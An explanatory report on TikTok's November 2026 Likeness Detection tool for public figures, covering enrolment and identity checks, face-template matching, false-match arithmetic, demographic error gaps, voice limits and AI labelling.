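# TikTok's Likeness Detection Tool and deepfakes of public figures

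## What did TikTok announce in November 2026?

On Friday 20 November 2026, TikTok, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance, announced the worldwide launch of Likeness Detection, which it is introducing gradually. The tool searches TikTok for AI-generated content that shows the faces of people who have signed up and alerts them, so they can report the content to TikTok. The news agency AFP reported in *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (CP24, 2026) that politicians and accounts with many followers can use the tool to find AI-generated content that uses their image without consent.

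TikTok presented the tool as a defence against disinformation before the European elections of 2027. Francesca Scapolo, who leads the company's government relations for European elections, said at TikTok's safety and innovation event in London that "protecting the integrity of the elections is one of the most critical responsibilities" of the company. Scapolo added that the tool would help politicians and governments find "potentially AI-generated content" that other people had shared "potentially without their consent". The word "potentially" is accurate in both places, because the software can only estimate whether a video came from an AI system and cannot determine what the person in the video agreed to.

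### Deepfakes and likenesses

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. For example, a clip might use a software-generated face and voice to make a candidate appear to announce her withdrawal from a race. AFP's definition also includes text, but a tool that searches for faces could not find a forged written statement.

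A person's likeness is the features others recognise them by, mainly the face and sometimes the voice. It is unclear whether TikTok's tool covers voices. Libertad Digital's *TikTok lanza una herramienta abierta para detectar contenidos creados con inteligencia artificial* (2026), a Spanish news report on the launch, describes a search for misuse of the face or voice, but other accounts mention only the face or image. The sign-up process also suggests that voices are not covered, because people in the United States test proved their identity with a selfie scan and an identity document, neither of which gives TikTok a voice to compare. Until TikTok says otherwise, it is safer to assume that the tool would miss a cloned voice laid over unrelated pictures.

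Likeness detection means searching a platform's content for AI-generated copies of people who have signed up for the service. YouTube built such a tool before TikTok did, and YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* compares it to Content ID, its system for finding copyrighted music and film in new uploads. The comparison is only partly helpful, because Content ID looks for copies of a particular recording supplied by the rights holder. A deepfake of a minister may show a scene that nobody filmed, so the system has no original recording to compare it with and has to look for the minister's face instead.

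A face alone proves little, though, because the minister's face also appears in genuine news footage, parodies, and AI-generated clips made by the minister's own staff. The tool therefore has to look for AI-generated content in particular, and the person who signed up then has to judge what it finds. A post or account that the system shows that person is called a match, but it is only a suspicion and may be wrong.

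TikTok's tool is opt-in, so it looks only for people who have enrolled by passing an identity check and agreeing to the search. A candidate who never enrols will get no alerts, however many deepfakes of them are circulating. TikTok has a good reason to require enrolment, because it cannot search for a face without first holding data about it. *Following YouTube, TikTok also began testing its own AI portrait recognition tool* (Claire, 2026) contrasts this opt-in design with a feature that Meta introduced in July 2026. Meta's feature let users make AI images from other people's public Instagram photos and included every account by default. Meta withdrew it within three days. Although Meta's feature produced likenesses and TikTok's tool finds them, the episode shows how people react when a company uses their faces without asking.

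### From a test with creators to a worldwide launch

The public first learned of the tool on 17 July 2026, when the social media consultant Matt Navarra posted on X that TikTok was testing it with some creators in the United States. *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported the test the same day. Zachary Kizer, a spokesperson for TikTok in the United States, confirmed it in The Verge's *TikTok is testing an AI likeness detection tool*.

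The test version already had the features TikTok announced in November. Creators opted in, verified their identity through an outside company, reviewed the posts and accounts the system flagged, and reported those that used their image without permission. Dragomir adds in *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube's Playbook on Deepfakes* that the system scanned newly uploaded content. If the worldwide version works the same way, a deepfake posted before its target enrolled might never be flagged. TikTok did not say in July how many creators were taking part or when it might expand the test.

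TikTok's likeness detection tool went worldwide in November 2026, four months after the American test. *Contenus générés par l'IA* (2026), AFP's French report in Noovo Info, mentions that TikTok also said in July that it was taking action against accounts that post only AI-generated videos. The launch coverage gives no results from the American test, such as how many matches the system showed to creators, how many of those were false, and how many reports led to a removal. These numbers would give a politician some idea of how useful enrolling is.

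The main change between July and November was in the tool's intended users. In July, TikTok offered it to creators who worried about impersonators. In November, TikTok's government relations lead for elections spoke about the tool, and AFP and Euronews headlines described it as a tool for public figures. YouTube had also started with creators and later added a pilot group of government officials, journalists and political candidates. Protecting creators remains one of the TikTok tool's purposes, however. *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), published in a trade publication, describes the November launch as a way to protect creators' intellectual property and does not present it as an election measure.

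### Who may enrol, and in which countries

This double purpose probably explains why the reports differ on who may use the tool. AFP lists politicians and accounts with many followers, as does the Austrian agency APA in News.at's *Tiktok führt Werkzeug zum Erkennen von KI-Desinformation ein* (2026). Kitson's *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (2026) lists politicians and government officials, while Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026) describes it as a tool for politicians. Libertad Digital mentions only verified creators.

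*TikTok lanza herramientas contra desinformación con IA antes de elecciones europeas* (2026), a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle published by Teletica, gives the fullest list: verified creators, politicians, public figures and accounts with many followers. This list covers everyone named in the other versions if government officials count as public figures, as Scapolo's remark about "politicians and government" suggests. The shorter lists are best read as selections from it for different readerships.

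Some of the eligibility rules are unclear. Deutsche Welle says that verified creators must meet certain requirements to register but does not list them, and neither it nor AFP gives the number of followers an account needs. "Verified" could mean that an account has TikTok's verification badge or that its owner has passed the tool's own identity check. It is also unclear whether politicians without a TikTok account can enrol. This matters because viewers have no official account on the platform with which to compare a fake of them. Candidates for local office are politicians, but few have a large following, so most will be excluded if TikTok applies a follower threshold to everyone.

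AFP and APA both describe the launch as global, but neither lists the countries where the tool already works or the order in which others will get it. The coverage mentions Italy, France and Greece as countries that will hold elections in 2027, but this does not mean that politicians there can already enrol.

It is unconfirmed whether the July test in the United States has become a general release, open to American politicians as well as to some creators. A "global" launch would ordinarily include the country, but a separate company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, has provided the platform there since 22 January 2026, according to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general. A spokesperson for the American business confirmed the July test, but the November coverage contains no statement from the company about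 the launch. The TikTok staff whom the press quoted on the tool that month hold global or European posts.

Someone in the United States can post a deepfake of a French candidate, and French users may see it. TikTok has not said whether the search for an enrolled face in Europe also covers uploads made through the American company.

### The London event

The reports also differ on the day of the event. AFP places Scapolo's remarks on Thursday 19 November, while Deutsche Welle writes that TikTok launched its new tools during the forum on Friday 20 November. The timing of the first articles supports AFP's date, because Libertad Digital published its report on what TikTok had presented in London at 7.24 on Friday morning, Spanish time (6.24 in London). The Friday date does fit the release. The Spanish agency EFE, in ABC Color's *TikTok presenta una herramienta para verificar si un contenido está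 hecho con IA* (2026), dated its London story 20 November and said that one of the other new tools was starting that day. TikTok most likely presented its plans on Thursday and made them public on Friday, although a forum held over both days would fit the reports equally well.

Sources also differ on the event's name. Hutchinson calls it TikTok's third Safety and Innovation Summit, while the title of TikTok's own newsroom post uses "2026 TikTok Safety and Innovation Forum". In November 2025, TikTok (2025) announced a set of safety measures at what it then called its European Trust and Safety Forum.

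Much of the coverage goes back to AFP, which discloses at the end of its report that TikTok pays it and more than a dozen other fact-checking organisations to verify videos in several countries. Deutsche Welle repeats the disclosure, but APA's shorter text, which includes the same remarks by Scapolo, omits it. There is no sign that the money softened AFP's report, which also notes that TikTok said in 2025 that better technology would allow it to cut moderation jobs. A more serious limitation is that AFP, APA and Deutsche Welle all describe the tool as TikTok describes it. None of them reports trying it or quotes a politician who has enrolled.

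TikTok announced several other measures alongside the likeness tool. One was a public web page where anyone, with or without a TikTok account, can check whether a file came from TikTok's own AI tools. TikTok told reporters that people had made more than five billion videos with those tools, and Deutsche Welle notes that some AI-made posts lack the notice that is supposed to identify them. Viewers can use the page to check a video they already doubt, while the likeness tool alerts people to videos they may not have known existed.

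Tom Varghese, TikTok's global head of public policy for AI, said that after a report, TikTok will remove content that breaks its rules on harmful, misleading or non-consensual depictions of people. An alert or a report from the person depicted therefore does not by itself remove a post, because TikTok's safety staff must first find that it breaks a rule.

The remaining announcements concerned children. Parents will be able to see which accounts their children add or block and who they exchange messages with, but not what the messages contain. TikTok is also working with specialist institutions, including Boston Children's Hospital, on alerts for parents when a child repeatedly searches for material about self-harm or suicide. Hutchinson also mentions new resources for schools.

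The Spanish foundation Maldita.es had found more than a thousand videos of child sexual abuse on TikTok, and Deutsche Welle reports that the investigation featured prominently at the forum. Valiant Richey, whose responsibilities at TikTok include partnerships and elections, told the audience that the platform bans all such material but that criminals find ways around the ban, and that TikTok was improving its safeguards.

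## How does a public figure sign up and review matches?

The best descriptions of how people enrol in Likeness Detection and deal with its matches come from the July test in the United States, because its sign-up screens became public. Reports on the worldwide launch describe the same steps in less detail, so some features of the test may have been dropped.

### Opting in and the identity check

Suppose the tool has reached Italy, and an Italian member of parliament with a large TikTok following wants to enrol. Her first step is to opt in, but the launch coverage does not explain where in the app she would do this, or whether she can apply herself or has to wait for an invitation.

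She then has to prove her identity. Dragomir reports that in the July test, the online identity verification company Jumio carried out the live selfie scan and the document check. Such checks usually compare the person's live face with the photograph on the document. The selfie has to be live because anyone can download a photograph of a member of parliament.

An identity document such as a passport connects a person's face to a legal name, but it does not show that she sits in parliament or is standing for election. TikTok must therefore have some other way of deciding who counts as a politician, and it is unclear what that is. A sitting member can point to the parliament's website, but a first-time candidate may have little proof until the authorities publish the official list of candidates.

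It is unconfirmed whether Jumio also serves the worldwide version. Kitson mentions a "certified third party service", and Закон і Бізнес's *Полювання на дипфейки* (2026), a report in a Ukrainian legal weekly, mentions an accredited outside partner, but neither names the company. TikTok may well have kept Jumio, but it also works with at least one competitor, Incode, which checks identity documents and selfies when users appeal against decisions about their age. Incode advertises that this service runs "live across TikTok's markets". TikTok could be using either company for the likeness tool, or different companies in different countries. Before she scans her passport, the Italian member would do well to find out which company will handle the image.

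### Why TikTok has to check identity

YouTube also asks people for an official document and a short video of their face before it will search for their likeness. It says on its help page that the check helps to prevent "fraudulent and abusive uses of likeness detection", a reason that applies equally to TikTok.

One such abuse is surveillance. If a photograph were enough to enrol, a stalker could submit a picture of a woman and receive a running list of posts that seem to show her. The tool is supposed to return only AI-generated content, but it could mistakenly include genuine videos of her, which might reveal where she works or whom she spends time with. A government could track a dissident the same way.

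An impostor could also try to get posts removed. A rival who enrolled as the Italian member could report the member's own AI-made campaign videos as fakes published without her consent. TikTok's staff would struggle to recognize the complaint as false, because it would appear to come from the person who knows best whether she agreed to the videos. An overzealous supporter could also enroll as her and report parodies.

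The identity check does not prevent enrolled people from making false reports. A politician can prove her identity and then report an embarrassing but genuine recording as a deepfake. Only TikTok's safety staff can stop that, when they assess the report.

### Agreeing to the face search

TikTok needs the identity document only until the check is over, but it needs the face data for as long as it keeps searching. To recognise the Italian member in a video uploaded next month, it has to hold a face template, which is a list of numbers computed from pictures of her face. The notice that accompanied the July test warned creators that these data might count as biometric data, meaning bodily measurements that can identify a person. European law protects such data more strictly than most other personal information.

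Dragomir quotes Kizer, the American spokesperson who confirmed the July test, as saying at the time that TikTok "does not retain ID documents" and that it uses face data solely to search for a creator's likeness and spot possible misuse of it. The statement about ID documents covers TikTok, but not how long Jumio keeps the document or the selfie. Incode, by comparison, advertises that it redacts the document and discards the selfie in its own checks for TikTok. The statement about face data limits how TikTok may use the data but sets no date for deleting them.

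Kizer was also speaking for the American business about a test with creators, and the November coverage does not repeat either assurance for the worldwide version. In that coverage, Kitson reports that TikTok immediately deletes uploaded files and does not train AI systems on them, but this promise concerns the public web page for checking whether a file came from TikTok's AI tools. An enrolled politician cannot rely on it, because TikTok must keep her face template to continue searching for months.

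Meta gives more detail about the facial recognition it uses to find scams that misuse people's images. Its *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* explains that the company regenerates a user's face data every 12 months and deletes the data if the user later opts out. The launch coverage of TikTok's tool doesn't include comparable information. The Italian member would want to know whether leaving the tool erases her template, and whether TikTok would keep searching for her face for years if she left politics and forgot she had enrolled.

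### From an alert to a report

After a public figure enrols, the system scans TikTok automatically and messages her each time it detects a suspicious video or profile, according to Закон і Бізнес. Flagging profiles is useful because someone who runs a fake account in her name can replace every video that TikTok removes. It is unclear how the system identifies a suspicious account. The match might be based on the profile picture, for instance, or on a series of suspicious posts.

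Accounts of the July test differ on which posts the system searches. Dragomir writes that it scans newly uploaded content, whereas RouteNote's *TikTok tests AI deepfake detection to help creators protect their likeness* refers to AI-generated content "across the platform". The two may be compatible, since RouteNote's phrase could mean that the search covers every account. Dragomir's wording is the better guide because it is more precise, and RouteNote relies on a report in Digital Music News, but neither writer quotes TikTok on this point. Because the tool may not search older posts, a cautious politician would enrol well before the campaign begins and have somebody look for older deepfakes by hand.

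The Italian member's first alert might lead her to three videos. One shows a fabricated version of her promising to cut pensions. Another is a clip that her own campaign made with an AI tool. The third is a false match, an AI-generated music video whose singer happens to look like her. The software could treat all three alike, because each contains a face like hers and signs of AI generation. She can sort them quickly because she knows what she has said and what her campaign has produced.

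She reports the first video and leaves the other two alone. She can report it inside the tool, according to Закон і Бізнес, and the report goes directly to TikTok's safety teams, according to *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections* (Chen, 2026).

The descriptions of the tool do not mention a way to mark a match as false, or to tell TikTok that a particular account may use her likeness. If she cannot do either, every new AI-made clip from her own campaign could set off another alert. The descriptions also do not mention TikTok limiting the spread of a flagged post before she reviews it. Without such a limit, the pensions video would keep gaining viewers until she opened the alert and TikTok's staff acted on her report.

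### The work this makes for a campaign

The tool saves a campaign from searching TikTok by hand, but someone still has to review the matches. Chen points out that TikTok has published no accuracy figures, so it is hard to predict how long this will take. If a well-known candidate received 200 matches a day, spending one minute on each would take more than three hours, and most of that time would be wasted if most of the matches were false.

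A party leader can have a press office review matches, but a candidate for a regional council may have only one volunteer who handles social media in the evenings. The candidate will probably get far fewer matches and may have little to review, but an alert that arrives late on the night before the vote is of little use if nobody opens it until morning.

It therefore matters whether staff can act for a politician. If the worldwide version also requires a live selfie, the politician has to be present for the identity check, but an assistant could review the matches afterwards. Some politicians would strongly prefer this, because the matches may include sexual deepfakes of them. In April, YouTube opened its tool to talent agencies and management companies as well as the celebrities they represent, according to its *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). The coverage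 of TikTok's launch mentions no similar arrangement for parties or campaign staff.

Staff who run a politician's TikTok account might be able to open the alerts with the same login. This would be worse than giving staff their own access, because TikTok could not tell whether the politician or an assistant had filed a report, and a former employee who still had the password could file false ones.

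A shared login also works only if the politician has a TikTok account, and it is still unclear whether she needs one to use the tool. Most of the evidence suggests that she does. The July test was for creators, who have accounts by definition, and 新浪网's *TikTok上线AI深度伪造检测工具，为创造者推出“肖像检测”功能* (2026), a Chinese report on the November announcement, still presents the tool as a feature for creators. However, AFP lists politicians separately from accounts with many followers, so politicians without an account may be eligible. YouTube decided in April to let entertainers enrol whether or not they have a channel. TikTok has to deliver its alerts somewhere, so it may at least require a politician to open an account, even if she never posts.

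Enrolment would also be harder for parties if TikTok required each person to enrol separately, as YouTube does for each person who appears on camera. A party that wanted to protect 40 candidates would have to persuade all 40 to provide an identity document and a face scan. It could not enrol its own account and upload their campaign portraits instead.

### Candidates who never enrol

Some candidates will never hear of the tool, and others will not qualify for it. Still others may decline because they do not want to give their face data to a company with a Chinese owner.

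TikTok's rules on deepfakes protect public figures whether or not they enrol. *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, a TikTok page from 2024 or earlier, prohibits AI-generated content that falsely shows public figures making or receiving an endorsement. It also describes how TikTok uses its own detection technology and alerts from others to find AI-generated content that breaks its rules. Fact-checkers who work with TikTok can examine a suspicious video of any candidate, and anyone who sees such a video can report it in the usual way.

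Candidates who don't sign up can still complain about a deepfake, but they have to find out about it some other way. A party leader will usually hear quickly, because journalists and supporters are watching. A little-known candidate has fewer people watching and may not hear of a video until it has spread through her constituency, so an automatic search could help her more.

Enrolled figures might also have their reports handled faster, since the tool sends them directly to TikTok's safety staff. But the launch coverage gives no response times for these reports or for those from ordinary users.

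## How does software find copies of a face?

TikTok has not published how Likeness Detection finds a face, but the tool probably works like most face search systems. The software takes still frames from a video, locates the faces in them, turns each face into a list of numbers and compares that list with those stored for enrolled people. If two lists are similar enough, it reports a match.

The best public evidence on how well this works comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests many companies' face recognition software on the same pictures. Its results show what good software can do, but TikTok's software may do better or worse.

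### From a video to a face template

Suppose somebody uploads a one-minute video in which a fabricated version of the Italian member of parliament promises to cut pensions. At 30 frames a second, the video contains 1,800 still pictures, most nearly identical to their neighbours. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes a test that allowed the software up to 1.5 seconds for each person in each frame on a single processor core. At that speed, analysing every frame could take 45 minutes. TikTok has faster hardware but a vast number of videos to check, so it would normally examine a sample, such as one frame per second. The software would then miss a face that appears for half a second between two sampled frames.

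In each sampled frame, the software locates every face. It can also track a person from one frame to the next, so that 40 pictures of the same speaker count as one face and the system can use the clearest. Then it aligns the face by rotating and scaling the picture until the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. Without this step, the position of the speaker's head would affect the comparison.

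A neural network, a program that has learned its task from examples, converts the aligned picture into a face template, which is often a list of 512 numbers. Engineers usually call these templates "embeddings", as does Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*. Developers train the network on photographs of many thousands of people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. No single number represents the length of the nose or the colour of the eyes. The network also learns to disregard what varies between photographs of the same person, such as the lighting, expression and background.

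The enrolled person's template has to come from the same network, because lists from two different networks can't be compared. TikTok presumably computes the template from the selfie scan. A system can also combine several pictures and video clips of a person, as NIST did in some of its tests, which should help it recognize faces seen from the side. It is unclear whether TikTok adds pictures from a politician's own account.

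### Comparing two templates

The system next computes a similarity score for the face in the video and each enrolled person. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats each template as an arrow and depends on the angle between the two arrows. For templates a and b with n numbers each, the formula is:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ², and ‖b‖ is the length of b. The score is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

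To illustrate the arithmetic with templates of only two numbers, suppose the Italian member's enrolled template is (3, 4) and the face in the pensions video produces (4, 3). Multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both arrows have a length of 5, so the score is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A stranger with the template (−4, 3) would score 0 against the enrolled template, because −12 + 12 = 0.

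NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading similarity scores as probabilities and adds that developers use different scales. A score of 0.96, for example, does not mean there is a 96% chance that two faces belong to the same person. If TikTok ever showed politicians a score beside each match, they would need to know how often matches with that score are correct.

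The simplest systems compare each new face with every enrolled template. Others save time by arranging the templates in an index that lets them skip most of the comparisons. NIST points out that deleting one person from such an index may not be simple. A politician who leaves the tool and wants TikTok to erase her template might have to wait while TikTok rebuilds the index.

### Setting the threshold

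The system's operator chooses a threshold, and the software flags every pair of templates that scores at or above it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the software to miss more genuine copies. No threshold avoids both errors, because a blurred picture of the right person can score lower than a sharp picture of a lookalike.

Engineers measure the two errors separately. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The miss rate is the share of searches for an enrolled person that fail to find that person. Either rate alone is little evidence of accuracy, since a system that flagged everybody would have a miss rate of zero.

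Police investigators sometimes use no threshold. The software lists the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance, and an officer examines them. This would not work on TikTok, because nearly all the faces in its videos belong to people who have not enrolled, and for each of them the software would still list the politicians who looked most similar.

According to NIST, an operator may set the threshold to limit how many possible matches go to human reviewers. In TikTok's tool, the first reviewer is the politician. By setting the threshold, TikTok therefore decides how much reviewing her office has to do, and the launch coverage mentions no setting that would let her get more or fewer alerts.

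### How many false matches would a politician get?

Even a very low false match rate can produce many false matches when the number of comparisons is large. Suppose users upload videos containing 20 million faces a day and 1,000 people have enrolled (these figures do not come from TikTok). Comparing every face with every enrolled person takes 20 billion comparisons a day. If the software wrongly matches one pair in a million, it produces 20,000 false matches a day, or 20 for each enrolled person.

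Now suppose the platform first identifies the 5% of uploads that are AI-generated, and that these contain 5% of the faces. Only a million faces remain, and each enrolled person gets one false match a day.

| Faces searched each day | False match rate | False matches each day | For each enrolled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million (all uploads) | 1 in 1 million | 20,000 | 20 a day |
| 1 million (AI-generated only) | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 1 a day |
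| 1 million (AI-generated only) | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1 every ten days |

According to Dragomir, the sign-up screens in the July test described a search of AI-generated content, so TikTok probably narrows its search in a similar way. But either step can miss a deepfake. If the platform recognised 80% of deepfakes as AI-generated, and the face search then found the right person in 80% of those, the politician would hear about only 64% of the deepfakes.

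The last row of the table shows the effect of a stricter threshold. ROC, a face recognition software company, argues that one in a million may no longer be an ideal setting for tests that compare pairs of faces. It wants tests at one in 10 million and one in 100 million, although it concedes that these require a lot of data. Results at those settings would be much more informative for a platform that makes billions of comparisons a day.

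One false match a day is easier to tolerate when many real copies are circulating. A party leader targeted by 30 deepfakes a day would hardly notice it. A regional councillor whom nobody imitated for a month would get 30 false alerts in that time, and might stop opening them before a real deepfake appeared.

False matches would also be spread unevenly, which the averages don't show. If the Italian member resembles a popular creator who uses AI effects, she could get a false match every time that creator posts, and more when other accounts repost the clips. Another politician might get none for weeks. A button for dismissing a particular account would solve much of this.

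### How accurate is face recognition?

On good photographs, the best software makes few errors. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of enrolled people and gave a false alarm in one search out of 1,000. The example above has the same false alarm rate, because each uploaded face goes through 1,000 comparisons and one comparison in a million gives a false match.

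The leading programs are still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another developer, came first in a NIST search among 12 million people. In a separate test on visa and border photographs, it reports over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 submission. Lower-ranked programs also do well on such photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a newcomer whose best placing was 112th among more than 350 algorithms. On border photographs, its algorithm missed 1.08% of pairs showing the same person when set to wrongly match one in a million pairs showing different people.

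People in videos are harder to recognise because they move and turn their heads, and compression removes detail from the picture. Hom and colleagues tested 31 algorithms from 11 developers on several kinds of footage. The most relevant to politicians was television footage of celebrities, with 935 people enrolled. The best algorithm missed 20% of them, at a threshold that allowed 100 false positives in 699 minutes of video. In 2015, the best algorithm missed 62%. At an airport boarding gate, where people walk towards a camera, the best miss rate in the new test rounded to zero.

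The 20% figure is probably too pessimistic for many political deepfakes. Hom and colleagues attribute the difficulty to celebrities often appearing from the side and to enrolment pictures of equally variable quality. TikTok has a live selfie to compare against, at least if it follows the July test, and a forger who wants voters to believe a speech is real has reason to show the speaker's face clearly. A longer clip also gives the system more chances to find a match. NIST counted a person as found if any stretch of the video scored above the threshold, and a platform can apply the same rule.

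People often copy TikTok videos by recording the screen, crop them, and put captions or stickers over them. Each round of copying can make the face less clear, so the software might match the first upload of a deepfake but miss the tenth copy, even though voters would still easily recognise the politician.

The NIST figures also come from photographs and footage of real people, so they do not show how often the software would recognise somebody in a face swap, which puts one person's face on another's body, or in a video generated entirely by AI. A convincing deepfake ought to be easy to match, since its maker wants it to look like the target. But a face swap may keep the jaw and forehead of the person underneath, and the template would then describe a mixture of two people. Viewers may also recognise a politician by her hair, her glasses and the flag behind her, which the network has learned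 to ignore, so a crude fake could fool some voters and still score below the threshold.

### Differences between groups of people

Software that works well on average can work much worse for some people. One algorithm that NIST examined falsely matched different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, and different Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. The threshold was the same for both groups, and the pictures were good frontal portraits, so poor photography cannot explain the gap.

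Across the leading algorithms, false matches are generally more common for women, Asian and African faces, the old, and the very young, though there are exceptions. Miss rates differ much less between groups. NIST attributes these gaps to training. Developers may have used too few pictures of some groups, and may not have trained the software to make false matches equally rare for everyone.

The difference in error rates between groups of people depends heavily on the algorithm. NIST estimated that one algorithm's false match rate was about four times as high for West African women as for Eastern European women, while another's was about 60 times as high. TikTok has not said which software it uses or whether it has measured these differences, so an enrolled politician cannot know which of the two algorithms TikTok's software more closely resembles.

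NIST found that most false matches occur between people of the same sex and regional origin. Suppose that 100,000 of the million AI-generated faces in the example resemble women of a candidate's own regional origin. At one false match per million comparisons, she would get a false alert every ten days. At 60 times that rate, she would get six a day. If she gave up on the tool as a result, it would protect her less than it protects her colleagues, even though it had found every deepfake of her.

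NIST recommends setting the threshold based on the group with the most false matches. This would reduce false matches for that group but make the system miss more copies of everyone else's faces. TikTok might avoid this tradeoff by giving each enrolled person a separate threshold and raising it for those whose matches mostly turn out to be false. To do that, it would need politicians to report which matches were wrong.

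### Why a face match cannot prove a deepfake

A similarity score measures only how alike two faces are, so it does not show whether a video is real. If a television station posts the Italian member's real speech on pensions, her face in it should score very high, and a good deepfake of the same speech should score about as high. The network cannot separate the two because its developers trained it to give the same result for every picture of her. YouTube's tool, for instance, sometimes shows people genuine clips of themselves.

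The hardest case is a video that is mostly real. A forger can take a real video of the member speaking, replace the sound and alter only her lip movements to match. Her eyes, nose and forehead are unchanged, so the face search correctly finds her. Recognizing the video as fake then depends on whether other software detects the changes around her mouth or in the sound.

Lookalikes cause the opposite problem, because the software mistakes them for the person it is looking for. Identical twins are the extreme example. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, used pictures of 698 pairs of twins. Five leading algorithms wrongly matched identical twins in more than 99% of comparisons, and fraternal twins of the same sex in between 78% and 85%. At the threshold used, ordinary pairs of people produced a false match only once in 10,000 comparisons. Raising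 the threshold far enough to separate the twins would have made the software useless for recognising anyone.

Few politicians have a twin, but AI tools can generate any number of lookalikes. An advertiser may generate a woman in a suit who is not meant to be anyone in particular but happens to resemble a minister. Restricting the search to AI-generated content does not remove this false match, because the video is AI-generated. The minister herself may find it hard to tell whether the resemblance is accidental.

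If a comedian imitates the Italian member by wearing a wig and copying her accent, the search should find nothing, because he still has his own face. If he uses an AI filter to replace his face with hers, the search should find her face, and a check for AI generation should confirm that software made the picture. Both results would be correct, but the sketch might still be obvious satire that TikTok's rules allow, so a person has to watch it to find out.

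### Why voices need a separate search

Software can also recognise people by their voices, in similar steps. It first finds the parts of a recording that contain speech and separates the speakers. It then divides the speech into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies. A neural network uses these measurements to compute a voice template, which reflects how the person sounds and depends little on the words spoken. The system compares this template with the enrolled person's, often by cosine similarity, and flags scores above a threshold.

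Short clips, background noise and compression make voice matching less reliable, and many TikTok videos have music under the speech. False matches also add up, as they do with faces. If a system wrongly matched one pair of voices in 10,000, searching a million AI-generated clips a day would produce 100 false matches daily for each enrolled person. These figures are again illustrative, but errors on this scale might lead a platform to offer a face search first.

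A face search can't detect a forgery that uses only someone's voice. Somebody could clone the Italian member's voice, use it to fake a confession to taking a bribe, and present the result as a leaked telephone call over pictures of the parliament building. The video would contain no face to compare with hers. If the forger added a photograph of her, the search might find it, but the photograph would be genuine, so the tool would raise an alert only if other software recognised the sound as AI-generated. A voice-only forgery is also easier to make, since it needs no convincing video of her.

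There is little evidence that TikTok's tool covers voices. Libertad Digital reported that it does, but the article's subheading mentions only protection of the face. In July, TikTok's American spokesperson also mentioned only "facial information".

TikTok's July test took no voice recording at sign-up, but that does not rule out a voice search. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) described a tool that searches for a person's likeness, "namely their face", but YouTube's help page also provides for a search for "audio likeness". For this, YouTube processes the sound of videos the person has already posted, and says it may ask for a voice sample later. TikTok could do the same with a politician's account.

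The tool most likely searches only for faces. A voice template can identify a person too, so it would be odd for TikTok to collect voice templates and tell users only about their faces. A campaign that enrols its candidate would still need people to listen for forged recordings.

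## How does TikTok know that a video was made with AI?

Likeness Detection can miss a convincing deepfake of an enrolled politician even if the face search works perfectly. The July sign-up screens that Dragomir describes mention only a search of AI-generated content, so TikTok must also have some reason to think AI made the video. If TikTok's software can't distinguish the fabricated pensions speech from ordinary phone footage, the Italian member may never hear of it.

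The launch coverage mostly agrees. 新浪网, drawing on TikTok's press release, describes a tool for finding AI-generated content that may use a creator's likeness without permission. But Phelippeaux (2026), reporting on the London forum in *TikTok dévoile deux nouveaux outils de détection d’IA générative*, writes that the tool lists content resembling the creator on a dashboard, and the creator then reports the AI-generated items. Taken literally, this means the creator would have to separate the fakes from genuine clips. The wording is probably just loose, and TikTok's own sign-up screens are better evidence.

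Phelippeaux also reports that only a handful of creators have the tool so far and that TikTok will extend it to more over the coming months. Because so few people have it, outsiders can hardly test it by uploading deepfakes and checking which ones trigger an alert.

TikTok has four kinds of evidence that AI made a video: the creator's own label, signed data in the file, an invisible watermark, and an AI classifier's estimate. It has not said which of these the likeness tool uses.

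### Which check comes first?

TikTok has not disclosed whether it looks first for signs of AI or for the face. If both checks are fixed, the order doesn't change the result, because a video has to pass both. But the order affects how much computation the checks need, which limits how thorough each one can be.

Suppose users upload 20 million videos a day, and 5,000 of them show a face that resembles an enrolled person. If TikTok searched for faces first, it could run a slow, thorough classifier on those 5,000 videos, which would take too much computation to run on all 20 million. It could also accept weaker evidence of AI, since the enrolled person reviews every match. But TikTok would have to compute face templates for everyone who appears in ordinary videos, including people who have never heard of the tool.

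Looking for AI first avoids most of that. TikTok already labels AI-generated content for its viewers, so it could search only the videos it has labelled. The phrase "searches AI-generated content" on the sign-up screen suggests this order, though a few words are weak evidence. If it is right, the tool would miss any deepfake that TikTok hasn't labelled.

### The creator's own label

TikTok requires people to label realistic AI-generated content and provides tools for doing so, and an AI label appears on the post. According to TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), the label also shows whether the creator, TikTok's detection software, or one of TikTok's AI tools added it.

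Someone who makes a deepfake to deceive people has no reason to label it as AI-made. A comedian who puts the Italian member's face on a dancing pensioner may well add a label, but someone who wants voters to believe she will cut pensions will not. A likeness tool that relied on creators' labels would therefore be better at finding jokes than fakes meant to deceive.

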